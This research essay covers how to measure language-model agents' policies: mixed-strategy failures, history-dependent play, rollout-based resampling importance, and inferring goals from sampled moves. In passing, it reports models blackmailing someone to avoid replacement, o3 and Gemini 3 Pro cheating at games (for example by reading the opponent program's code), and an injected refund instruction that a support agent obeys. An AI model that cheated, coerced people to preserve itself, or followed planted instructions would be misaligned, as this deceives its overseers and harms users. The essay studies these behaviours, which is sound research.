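Raising the temperature may not fix an agent that is too predictable. Gu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2, and separately varied top-p and top-k, but no setting produced an acceptable fit. For the normal distribution, the largest p-value was 7 × 10⁻⁸.

Raising the temperature does not make GPT-4o choose options at stated probabilities, as Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. On some tasks, the logits of its top two options differed by 14 or more. At a temperature of 2, the maximum the service allows, a gap of 14 shrinks to 7, which still gives the less likely option a probability of only 0.0009. A 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which would take a temperature of about 17, and an even split is impossible at any finite temperature. Raising the temperature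 also moves every prompt towards an even split, even where the right policy is uneven, so an agent that needs different mixtures in different states would need a different temperature for each.

Base models, which have learned only to continue text, choose more evenly. Gu and colleagues turned off reasoning, asked for a random digit and read the probability of each one. OLMo3-7B-Think, which has had further training, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 per cent, while its base model gave every digit between 5 and 14 per cent. An opponent who always guessed the most likely digit would therefore be right 69 per cent of the time against the trained model and 14 per cent against the base model, compared with 10 per cent if all ten digits were equally likely.

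*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reports the same difference in games. Versions of Llama 3.1 played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's move probabilities and countered the most likely move. At 70 billion parameters, the base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, and the four versions with further training lost 21 to 50 more than they won. The true exploitability is probably higher for all of them, because countering the most likely move is not always the best reply, as the Mistral example shows.

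Jang and colleagues measured the change during training using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and ranges from 0 to 1. For OLMo-2, the average distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 in the base model and rose at each of three later training stages, reaching 0.44. Extra training on code did not cause a similar rise in a Qwen2.5 model.

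Yang and Zhang (*Failure to Mix*, 2025) suggest that the cause is reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer. That may contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the distance for a Mistral model rose from 0.20 to 0.45 although its developers describe only training on example answers, with no reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning also does not always worsen the match. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 matched a 70/30 target to within 0.02, better than its base model did, but failed the other four targets.

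### What agents state and what they play

Yang and Zhang asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each value of p. At p = 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 per cent of calls. It almost never answered "1" when p was below one half and almost always did when p was above it. Seven other models behaved the same way. This pattern held even when a model strongly preferred one word to another. Asked to choose "sun" or "moon" with equal probability, Gemini chose "sun" 98 per cent of the time, averaged over both orders of the words. When the requested probability of "sun" was lowered to 49 per cent, Gemini never chose it, even with "sun" listed first.

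The prompt gave the requested probabilities, so the models did not have to calculate them. A harder task described a genetic fragment that fits two genes equally well, with 1,000 earlier fragments from gene A and 1,500 from gene B. To preserve the proportions, an agent should assign such fragments to A 40 per cent of the time. All five models tested reached that conclusion in their reasoning but chose A in nearly 0 per cent of calls.

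| Task and model | Stated policy | Sampled policy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, Mistral (Silva) | heads 50% | heads 77.9% |
| Two options at 70/30, GPT-4o (Jang and colleagues) | 70% and 30% | 100% and 0% |
| Gene assignment, five models (Yang and Zhang) | A 40% | A near 0% |

GPT-4o described the 70/30 distribution accurately, but it only had to repeat numbers the prompt had just given it. The gene task is better evidence of what a model can work out, because the models had to derive the 40 per cent.

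Foster's experiments show the same gap in newer models, using a game whose equilibrium is less familiar. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. The table gives the prizes, Row's first, as multiples of a base amount.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Left earns Column p + 2(1 − p) and Right earns 2p + (1 − p), which are equal at p = 0.5. If Column plays Left with probability q, Top earns Row kq + (1 − q) and Bottom earns q + 2(1 − q), which are equal at q = 1/k. Raising k, Row's payoff when Row plays Top and Column plays Left, therefore changes Column's equilibrium strategy but not Row's.

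With reasoning on and k = 8, the six models playing Row chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. In a 2001 experiment, people chose Top 96 per cent of the time. A Column player who expects Top plays Right and earns nearly 2 instead of the equilibrium 1.5, while Row's earnings fall from 1.875 to about 1.

Foster read a random sample of replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. In every one, the model correctly computed the equilibrium mixture, then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that the equilibrium meant flipping a coin, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one". An experimenter who asked these agents for their strategy would get the correct mixture, but it would poorly predict how they play.

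### Many moves in one conversation

Asking an agent for many moves in one conversation often brings the move frequencies much closer to the target. The agent compensates for its earlier answers, which makes its next move predictable.

When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers per call at p = 0.49, the first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". With ten answers per call and p = 0.15, most models produced exactly one "1" in most runs. Independent draws would produce three or more "1"s in about 18 per cent of runs.

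Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose digits at random in several setups. When each prompt listed all the digits chosen so far, the overall frequencies were reasonably even, but the model tended to avoid digits it had just used, even after writing in its reasoning that earlier draws were irrelevant. When the prompt listed only the last digit, the model jumped back and forth between 7 and the low digits 1 and 2. When it had to write 1,024 digits in a single answer, they followed a pattern that repeated every ten places.

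People avoid repeats when they try to be random, and the models with further training that West and Potts tested also did so strongly. When asked for ten random integers from 0 to 10, these models most often produced a list with no repeats. A truly random list has no repeats about once in 650 attempts.

In a game, an opponent can exploit an agent that compensates for its earlier choices. Foster showed agents their previous choices in a sequence of ten and asked them to choose each of two options half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, while independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences. Anyone who counted the first nine choices could have predicted the tenth with certainty.

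Two agents playing each other can also match the equilibrium frequencies without playing randomly. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, ran 50-round games of matching pennies. Three larger models, answering without reasoning, came within 0.06 of the equilibrium frequencies on a distance measure where 0 is an exact match, but they did so by alternating between heads and tails. If two players alternate in step, their coins match every time and the matcher wins all 50 rounds, even though each player shows heads exactly half the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos observed such one-sided games at temperature zero.

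Other agents respond to the result of the last round. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports that in 50-round games of rock-paper-scissors, the next move depended significantly on whether the player had just won, lost or tied in 63 of 126 model runs (50 per cent) and for 36 of 90 people (40 per cent). Chance alone would produce about 6 such model runs. The difference between models and people is within sampling error.

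Equilibrium play in repeated matching pennies requires an agent to choose heads and tails with equal probability after every history, not just on average. Comparing the agent's choices after different histories, as for the prisoner's dilemma, can test this. An agent that alternates plays heads half the time overall, but its next move is always the opposite of its last one.

The right test depends on how the agent will run. A security agent that starts each request with an empty context should be sampled in independent calls, because attackers will face it under those conditions. For an agent whose prompt contains earlier rounds, independent calls with no history measure only its first move.

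### Giving the agent a source of chance

An agent can fail at a mixed strategy because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it cannot carry out the right ones. To test the second failure alone, Foster removed the opponent and told the models which probabilities to use, with nine targets from 1 to 99 per cent. The reasoning models nearly always chose the action with the higher target probability, and their average error was between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points. Giving them a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 reduced the error to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what sampling noise would produce.

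The tool did not fix the choice of probabilities. In the game, Haiku and Luna used it in most decisions, and an opponent's profit from them was no longer statistically detectable. Against the other four models, the opponent still gained about 4 to 14 per cent over the equilibrium payoff. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98 per cent of decisions when k was 2 but in only 7 per cent when k was 4 or 8, and went on playing Top. Foster estimated the opponent's profit by choosing the best reply on half of the answers and testing it on the other half.

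Silva's older experiment shows the opposite combination. When asked to choose by writing code, the Mistral model wrote a correct random draw for ordinary matching pennies. When Silva changed one prize so that the model should have shown heads one time in five, it still wrote a fifty-fifty draw.

The prompt can also supply a random number. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters reliably converted such numbers into evenly distributed digits. The four sizes that passed all had the same p-value, 0.23, as would happen if they had all converted the same numbers into the same digits without error.

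When an agent uses a random number in its prompt to choose its action, that number is part of the decision state. Calling the agent 100 times with an unchanged prompt will therefore return the same digit 100 times, making a perfectly random agent look deterministic. Estimating the policy requires drawing a new number for each call, as in actual use, and holding everything else fixed. Sampling with the number fixed is still useful as a separate check that the agent converts the number to the correct digit.

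### Whether the frequencies are a strategy

One might object that nobody chose these frequencies as a strategy, and that the distribution exists only because an experimenter asked the same question hundreds of times. Foster's prompt describes a one-time decision against an unknown participant, and the agent makes a single choice in each call, with no connection to the other calls. If the opponent plays the equilibrium, any choice is as good as any other, so an agent that computes the mixture and then picks Top has made no mistake.

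An opponent faces the same action frequencies whatever produced them. A company might have four guards who each always inspect one server, with no two inspecting the same one. If the company draws the guard on duty at random and the attacker cannot tell who it is, the servers are as safe as they would be with one guard who chose a server uniformly at random. The attacker can succeed at most 75 per cent of the time, even though no guard follows a mixed strategy. Likewise, an attacker who succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time against a Gemini agent doesn't need to know why the agent so rarely inspects a particular server.

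This reply holds only if the frequencies are conditioned on what the opponent can see, because an attacker who recognises the guard on duty will succeed every time. Gemma 4's even split in symmetric matching pennies offers no protection against an opponent who knows which action its prompt lists first. An opponent who meets the agent only once, and cannot sample the same model with a similar prompt, gains nothing from the agent's habits because they have no chance to learn them. This gives little protection when the model is widely available, since a few calls are enough to discover a move that the agent makes 97 per cent of the time.

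The reply determines how much the agent loses by playing its moves at these frequencies, but the frequencies don't show what it was trying to do. An agent that plays Top every time may have concluded that randomising is pointless in a single game, or it may have tried to randomise and failed, and the counts would be the same either way. Checking whether the agent used the random-number tool helps to distinguish these cases. When Foster prescribed the probabilities, all six models drew random numbers in at least 99 per cent of decisions and then followed them, so their earlier failure to mix was probably not a refusal or a misreading of the instruction. Gemma 4's play at higher prizes needs another explanation, because it could randomise but rarely did. It may have treated the larger prize as a reason to play Top, or the one-time game as a reason not to mix, and more samples of its moves would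 not show which.

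## Decisions that unfold over several free-text actions

A table of an agent's move probabilities in each position can be correct in every entry and still give the wrong probabilities for whole paths. Suppose an agent comes to a fork and goes LEFT or RIGHT with equal probability. Both routes lead to the same second fork, where the agent repeats its first choice. Over many runs, it goes LEFT half the time at each fork, so the table implies that all four paths are equally likely, even though the agent only ever takes LEFT-LEFT or RIGHT-RIGHT.

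| Path | According to the table | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| LEFT, then LEFT | 25% | 50% |
| LEFT, then RIGHT | 25% | 0% |
| RIGHT, then LEFT | 25% | 0% |
| RIGHT, then RIGHT | 25% | 50% |

An agent can behave like this only if its prompt reveals its earlier moves. For a memoryless agent, multiplying the table's entries along any path gives the correct probability of that path.

The error doesn't always matter. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that, under mild conditions, every history-dependent policy has a memoryless counterpart that makes each move in each state as often, on average, as the original policy does. This counterpart is the table of moves per state, so the table predicts the right average score if an agent's score is a sum of rewards for single moves.

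A table that matches how often the agent makes each move in each state can still produce very different runs. Laroche and colleagues' smallest example has one state and two moves, one that changes nothing and one that ends the run. If an agent always makes the first move four times and then stops, every run lasts five moves. The matching table continues with probability 4/5 and stops with probability 1/5. Its runs also last five moves on average, but only 8 per cent last exactly five, while 20 per cent end after one move and 11 per cent last more than ten.

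Dependence between actions matters when the harm comes from a combination of them. If an office agent opens a confidential file in half of its runs and emails an outsider in half, treating the two actions as independent gives an estimate of 25 per cent for runs with both. The true share could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent.

### Conditioning on the whole history

The chain rule of probability removes the error. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the full history in the prompt at each step. For a game without chance events, the probability of a sequence of T actions is

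P(a₁, …, a_T) = π(a₁ | h₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × … × π(a_T | h_T).

If the environment is random, the product also includes the probability of each observation. At the forks, LEFT followed by LEFT has probability 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, and LEFT followed by RIGHT has probability 1/2 × 0 = 0. A language-model agent's policy can be described exactly in the same way, with one row for each decision state instead of one for each cell.

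The problem is that the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of steps. Five steps with four moves each give 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences. The agent can face a decision after any of 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 histories, and sampling each history 385 times takes 131,285 calls. With ten steps, there are 349,525 histories, and the same sampling would take about 135 million calls.

When actions are free text, almost every history occurs only once. Yagubyan (2026, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and arranging a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same input, so all the variation came from the models. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The arguments they gave the tools agreed less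 (0.69). Their final messages matched word for word in under 5 per cent of cases, even when the tool sequences were identical.

Agents with only a few tools can still take several different sequences of actions on the same task. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave agents three tools for answering factual questions: search, retrieve and finish. Ten runs on the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences on average, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the agreement between pairs of runs fell from 0.38 at the first step to 0.13 at the third.

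One changed action can also take an agent to a different part of its environment. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers took the action a web agent had chosen off its list of options and ran the model again. At the next step, the new run and the original chose the same action in only 28 per cent of pairs, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words. Two runs with no action removed would also diverge, so the removal may explain only part of the difference.

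A researcher can make histories repeat by grouping texts that mean the same thing. But if the agent responds to a difference that the grouping ignores, the problem of the two forks returns, because the merged histories omit that difference just as the table of cells omitted the first turn.

### Measuring how far two runs drift apart

Instead of listing paths, a researcher can measure how much two runs from the same history disagree. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, compare the two runs' first actions, then their second actions, and so on. A language model scores each pair 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. With d for this score and γ for a factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight, the divergence of history h is

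U(h) = E[d(a₁, a₁′) + γ d(a₂, a₂′) + γ² d(a₃, a₃′) + …].

An agent that always does equivalent things has a score, U, of 0. If U is below 0.25, some group of equivalent next actions has probability at least 1 − 2U. For example, if U is 0.1, the agent has at least an 80 per cent chance of choosing an action from that group.

However, the score doesn't show which choices tend to occur together. Two runs of the agent at the two forks disagree at each fork with probability one half. If only the forks count as steps and γ is 0.9, U is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. An agent that tossed a new coin at the second fork would also score 0.95, because the score only adds up the expected disagreement at each step. The score also compares actions at the same step number, so a run with one harmless extra look-up may seem to disagree with the other run from then on.

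An agent can also be consistent but wrong. The four main models in Mehta's study gave consistent but wrong answers to between 5.5 and 10 per cent of the questions. When Abichandani and colleagues trained models to lower their divergence, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on one set of tasks but stayed at about 0.87 on another. On one task in the second set, the trained model's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125.

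### Sampling outcomes instead of next moves

A researcher can sample repeatedly from a history that never recurs by restoring it from a recorded run. The researcher picks a point in the run, restores everything as it was, and lets the agent continue to the end many times. Each continuation, called a rollout, starts from a copy of the same history, and the researcher records only its outcome, such as whether the agent won. This is still fixed-state sampling, but it samples the outcome of the run instead of the next move.

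Sampling outcomes just before and just after an action shows how much the action changed the agent's prospects. Gerson and Aditya, who applied the method to game-playing agents, define the resampling importance of action A_i as

E[m | x, A₁, …, A_i] − E[m | x, A₁, …, A_(i−1)],

where x is the prompt and m is a score for the outcome, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The first term keeps the action and redraws everything after it. The second redraws the action as well.

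Suppose a recorded run went RIGHT at both forks, and let m be 1 if a run ends on the right and 0 otherwise. The expected value of m is 0.5 before the first turn and 1 after each turn, so the first turn has an importance of 0.5 and the second has an importance of 0. A table of moves per cell would not show this difference, because it would give RIGHT a 50% chance at both forks.

The importances in a run add up to its actual outcome minus the outcome expected at the start, because the terms in between cancel. A run with an unusual ending must therefore contain at least one action that looks important. Suppose an agent cheats in 20 per cent of its runs, and a random draw at the last action always decides whether it cheats. In every run where it does, that action has an importance of 0.8, although nothing earlier led up to it. An important action in a single run is therefore weak evidence of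 a pattern, but the evidence is stronger if the same kind of action is important in many runs.

An action can have zero importance and still be necessary. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a step's effect on the expected outcome from its necessity, which depends on what would have happened without the step. If an agent needs a key to win and fetches it every time, resampling that action doesn't change the expected outcome, so the action's importance is zero.

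The relation between the two is simple. Let r be the probability that a redraw repeats the recorded action, K the expected outcome after that action and D the expected outcome after a different one. Redrawing gives rK + (1 − r)D on average, so

importance = K − rK − (1 − r)D = (1 − r)(K − D).

With r = 0.9, K = 0.8 and D = 0.2, the importance is only 0.06, although doing something else would lower the expected outcome by 0.6. To estimate the 0.6 difference directly, the researcher must discard the redraws that repeat the action, which leaves about 2 of every 20.

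### From sentences to whole actions

The method was first applied to sentences in a reasoning trace. For *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They generated 100 rollouts from each sentence and compared the final answers with and without that sentence. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so resampling all 20 takes about 288,000 rollouts.

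Mathematics problems have many possible answers, so they compared distributions of answers using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This measure is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different, but it doesn't show whether a sentence made the right answer more or less likely. They also made a second version that drops redraws too similar to the original sentence, for the reason given by the formula above.

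The most important sentences by this second measure tended to state a plan or express doubt about an earlier step, whereas with forced answers they had tended to be calculations. A forced answer cannot reflect calculations that the model hasn't yet written, even if its plan already makes them nearly certain. A rollout lets the model carry them out, so the second measure attributes their effect to the plan.

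Dropping similar redraws isn't always enough, because a model can leave out an idea and return to it three sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore removed an idea each time it came back, counted the removals it took until the idea stayed away, and compared outcomes using only rollouts in which it never returned. They tested four open-weight models in a fictional scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Rollouts in which an idea never returns are not a random selection, so they may differ from the others in ways that also affect the outcome.

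*Thought Branches* also tested the effect of inserting sentences into a trace. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had effects close to zero, as did sentences taken from other traces. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. For agents, this suggests replacing an action with another sampled from the agent given the same history, rather than with one the researcher wrote.

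Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, redrew whole agent steps to find which one caused a failure. In the main example, a customer hides an instruction to issue a full refund in a message to a support agent. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and confirms it. The harmful step is the refund itself, but the agent had decided on it one step earlier.

The program resamples one step of a recorded run, runs the agent forward several times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded outcome. Resampling a step also resamples everything after it, so steps before the decision appear to matter too. Suppose a bad run has three steps, and only the second, which goes wrong 30 per cent of the time, affects the outcome. Resampling either the first or the second step would then give a bad outcome 30 per cent of the time, so the first step would appear to matter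 as much as the second.

| Step redrawn | Share of bad outcomes | Change from the recorded run | Resampling importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Shah solves this by attributing the outcome to the last step at which redrawing still changes it by a statistically significant amount, here step 2. Resampling importance gives the same answer without a special rule, because it compares each point with the one just before it. Shah's rule can also mislead when there are many rollouts. If the agent cancelled the refund 5 per cent of the time at step 3, enough rollouts would make that small effect significant, and the rule would select step 3.

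Failures that require two mistakes are harder to attribute. Suppose each of two steps goes wrong independently with probability 0.3, and the outcome is bad only if both do. In a bad run, the probability of a bad outcome rises from 0.09 to 0.3 after the first mistake and to 1 after the second. The steps' importances are therefore 0.21 and 0.70, and the second mistake gets more of the blame only because it came later. To address this, Shah also computes Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be fixed. Each step's Shapley value is ½ × (0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455, and in a test with these probabilities the program estimated 0.44 and 0.45.

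Equal shares are sensible here, but computing them requires holding a later action fixed while resampling an earlier one. With a real agent, this can put the later action in a history where the agent would never have taken it. Handwritten sentences have the same weakness. Shah's accuracy tests used artificial models with known causes, so they don't show how serious this problem is.

### Hints and cheating in tic-tac-toe and chess

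Gerson and Aditya used rollouts to study when o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro cheat at games they can't win fairly. In a two-week project for MATS, a research training programme, they had the models play chess and a six-by-six version of tic-tac-toe against strong programs. Agents gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. They first played a practice game. In the official game, they could cheat, as some did, or ask for a hint, which gave them an optimal move but took away a fixed number of points.

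The main measure was the share of runs with a hint among those with either a hint or cheating. If an agent did both, only the first counted. With 20 rollouts at each penalty level, the share of hints fell roughly linearly as the point penalty for a hint rose. In both games, GPT-5 was the most inclined to take hints and Gemini 3 Pro the most inclined to cheat. At a penalty of 11 points, winning with a hint is no better than losing, and all three models almost never asked for one, though three weaker models often still did.

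A share estimated from 20 rollouts has a margin of error of up to 0.22, so a difference in the share between two neighbouring prices is weak evidence of a real change. The decline over the whole range of prices is much better supported, because it appeared in three models and two games.

To find out where a run turned towards cheating, Gerson and Aditya picked four o3 runs at random, two that ended in cheating and two that ended with a hint. For each action, they resampled the run 20 times with the action kept and 20 times with it redrawn. In the cheating runs, the most important action was an attempt to read the opposing program's code. The attempt failed, so its effect can't have come from giving the agent useful information. In the runs with a hint, the most important actions came when the agent started the practice game instead. In one of these runs, the share of resampled runs that ended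 with a hint rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8 over a few actions.

If all 20 rollouts counted at both points, the standard error of that rise would be

√(0.5 × 0.5/20 + 0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.143.

The rise of 0.3 is therefore about two standard errors, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58. But rollouts with neither a hint nor cheating don't count toward the estimate. If excluding them left 12 of the 20 rollouts at each point, the standard error would be 0.185 and the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.66, which includes zero.

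Picking out the largest change in a run further weakens the evidence, because the largest of ten independent differences with no real effect is, on average, about 1.5 standard errors above zero. But all four runs pointed to the same choice, between reading the code and starting to play. Before the resampling began, a separate comparison of many o3 runs had also linked attempts to read the code with cheating. Gerson and Aditya call the result moderate evidence, which seems about right for this model in this game.

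The method found no such pattern in GPT-5. In one cheating run, the action with the greatest importance never recurred in 20 redraws, so the agent may have done something rare. In another run, none of the 20 rollouts from one point included hints or cheating, so the ratio was undefined. At the next point, one rollout included a hint and one included cheating, so a share of 0.5 rested on two rollouts. Reporting hints, cheating and neither as three shares of all rollouts would avoid both problems. It would also show changes the ratio can hide. For example, o3 and GPT-5 each asked for hints more often and cheated more often after losing the practice game than after winning it.

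A more precise study would test fewer points. Measuring a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 with a margin of 0.10 takes 158 rollouts at each point, or 316 for one action chosen in advance. Resampling every action in a ten-action run with the same precision takes 11 points and 1,738 rollouts. Gerson and Aditya sampled one GPT-5 history more heavily, from a point after the agent had lost its practice game. The agent cheated in 43 of 200 rollouts, which gives an interval from 16 to 28 per cent. This is a good estimate of the cheating rate for that history, but it doesn't show how much the rate varies between histories.

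Spreading the rollouts over many runs can be better for learning about an agent in general. In another experiment in *Thought Branches*, a model decided whether to invite job applicants to an interview. Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of an application, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects of similar sentences across traces. The estimate for any one sentence is very unreliable, but the averages show which kinds of sentence usually affect the decision.

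### What has to be restored

A rollout measures the value of a point in a run only if the agent and its environment are both restored to their state at that point. On a small grid, this means putting the agent in a cell and sending the old prompt. An agent with a shell may have edited files, installed software and started programs, and these changes have to be restored too. If the prompt records that the agent deleted a file but the file is still there, the rollout starts from a situation that never occurred in the run.

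Several systems save such states automatically. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains coding agents by branching from earlier points in failed attempts, gives each attempt its own virtual machine. After every turn, it saves the whole file system and the matching agent context. Each branch writes its changes to a separate layer, so branches can't affect each other. *RippleCP* (2026) saves the files and everything the agent has seen, but not running programs or open tool sessions. A restore took 9.7 seconds on average. At that speed, doing one restore after another for the 1,738 rollouts above would take nearly five hours, not counting the rollouts themselves.

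The other participants' states need restoring too. The system in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), which tests agents in conversation with a simulated customer, saves the customer's internal state, the tools' database, the agent's working notes and a record of whose turn it is. An opponent in a game may likewise have a plan or a stored random seed. To estimate the average outcome, a researcher should keep the opponent's plan but draw new random numbers for it in each rollout. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes the opposite design, in which a physics simulator is restored to the same state in two branches and one thing is changed. Because the simulator is deterministic, every later difference between the branches comes from that change.

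Rollouts that share a database are not independent. If the first rollout books the last free room, none is left for the second. Mehta avoided this by using tools that only look things up. Real emails and payments can't be undone, so Shah tested the program with simulated tools.

The state also includes the agent's earlier reasoning, if the agent normally keeps it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that a model did better on long tasks when its earlier reasoning stayed in the context than when the program removed it before each call. Gerson and Aditya found that models without their earlier reasoning often reassessed the value of a hint and sometimes reached a different conclusion. A rollout that restores the moves but omits the reasoning therefore samples a different policy from the one the agent normally follows.

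A summary cannot replace the original history. Losing the practice game made o3 more likely to cheat or ask for a hint, but stating in the prompt that it had lost had almost no effect. GPT-5 responded to the statement, though less strongly than to actually losing the game.

Comparing the restored files and prompt with the saved ones is a better test of whether a restoration worked than checking that the agent repeats its recorded action. An agent with a random policy will often choose a different action even when its state has been restored perfectly.

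### What closed models prevent

The companies behind most leading models show users a summary of the reasoning, not the full text. A researcher can resample a complete action through the API but can't restart the model in the middle of its reasoning. Gerson and Aditya therefore worked with whole actions, each including the reasoning before it, the command and the result. When o3's attempt to read the code turned out to matter, they couldn't tell whether the attempt itself or the reasoning that led to it was the cause. The summaries contain hints, such as a wish to avoid paying for help, but they may omit or distort what the model wrote.

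The settings may not work as expected either. In Mehta's first tests, Gemini 3 Pro produced identical action sequences in more than 99 per cent of runs at a temperature of 0.7. The service didn't fully apply the temperature until Mehta also set top-p to 0.95. If the redraws never vary, every action has an importance of zero, so anyone using this method should first check that they differ.

Price is another limit. The two-week project cost about $3,000, and more than 95 per cent of that went on calls to closed models.

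With open weights, a researcher can hold an agent's reasoning fixed and resample only the action that follows. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) did this for an agent's first tool call, drawing 16 continuations. A language model then sorted the resulting calls by purpose into more than one group, so the reasoning had not determined what the agent would do. Continuing the run to its end from each of those calls would show how much of an action's importance comes from the call and how much from the reasoning before it.

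## What a sampled policy says about beliefs and goals

Researchers often want to describe an agent's goals or its beliefs about the situation, as well as how often it makes each move.

### From moves to a goal

Suppose an agent in the centre of the three-by-three grid moves towards the goal, in the top-right cell, in 95 of 100 calls. A natural inference runs as follows:

1. The agent usually moves towards the goal.
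2. An agent that wanted to reach the goal, and knew the layout, would usually move towards it.
3. Therefore the agent wants to reach the goal.

Fixed-state sampling supports the first premise, here with an interval from 89 to 98 per cent, and the second premise is hard to dispute. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent that wants something else can make the same moves. The counts favour one explanation over another only if they are more probable under that explanation. If two explanations both predict 95 per cent, 10,000 calls from this cell are no better than 100 at distinguishing them.

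One rival explanation is that the agent has a habit of going up or right, wherever the goal is. Another is that it wants the game to end soon, and reaching the goal ends the game. Conversely, an agent that wants the goal but reads the map as its mirror image will often move away from the goal, so the first premise is false even though the conclusion is true. The table shows what each agent does from the centre cell in the original grid and in two altered ones.

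| Grid | Wants the goal | Habit | Wants the game to end | Wants the goal, reads the map mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal top right | UP or RIGHT | UP or RIGHT | UP or RIGHT | UP or LEFT |
| Goal bottom left | DOWN or LEFT | UP or RIGHT | DOWN or LEFT | DOWN or RIGHT |
| Goal top right, exit without a prize just left of the centre | UP or RIGHT | UP or RIGHT | LEFT | UP or LEFT |

Three grids separate these four agents, but beliefs and goals can also compensate for each other. An agent that reads the map mirrored and wants to reach the cell opposite the goal makes the correct moves in the first two grids. Only its response to the exit reveals the difference, because it expects the exit on its right and avoids going that way.

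Arghal and colleagues looked for errors in gpt-oss-20b's internal representation of the grid. They used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a fact, such as what occupies a cell, from the model's internal activations. From the probes' predictions they built a decoded map for each decision and computed the best moves on it. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

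Some wrong moves would be correct on the decoded maps by chance, so the share that are needs a baseline. In a corridor with two ways out, a wrong move would be correct on about half of all maps that place the goal at random. In mazes with no circular paths, 37.4 per cent of the wrong moves were correct on the decoded maps, which chance could explain. On grids with few walls, the share was 88.4 per cent, which is harder to attribute to chance. Overall, the agent's moves also fitted the decoded maps less well than the real grids (82.5 against 86.9 per cent). Checking each wrong move against maps decoded from other decisions would show how much chance contributes.

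### Why many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning computes possible goals from an agent's actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

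More than one reward always fits an observed policy. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal. Two informative rewards can also make the same observed behaviour optimal, as "reach the goal" and "end the game" do in the first row of the table.

A sampled policy contains more information than a list of best moves, because it shows how strongly the agent favours one move over another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that trade reward against randomness, which leads to a softmax policy. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, s′ the state that follows action a, and γ the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of taking action a is its reward plus the discounted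 value of what follows, r(s, a) + γV(s′). If λ sets how random the agent is, the softmax gives

λ ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Rearranging gives every reward that fits the policy:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′).

The policy determines only the first term. Any choice of numbers for V produces a reward that explains the policy perfectly, so the solution has one free number per state.

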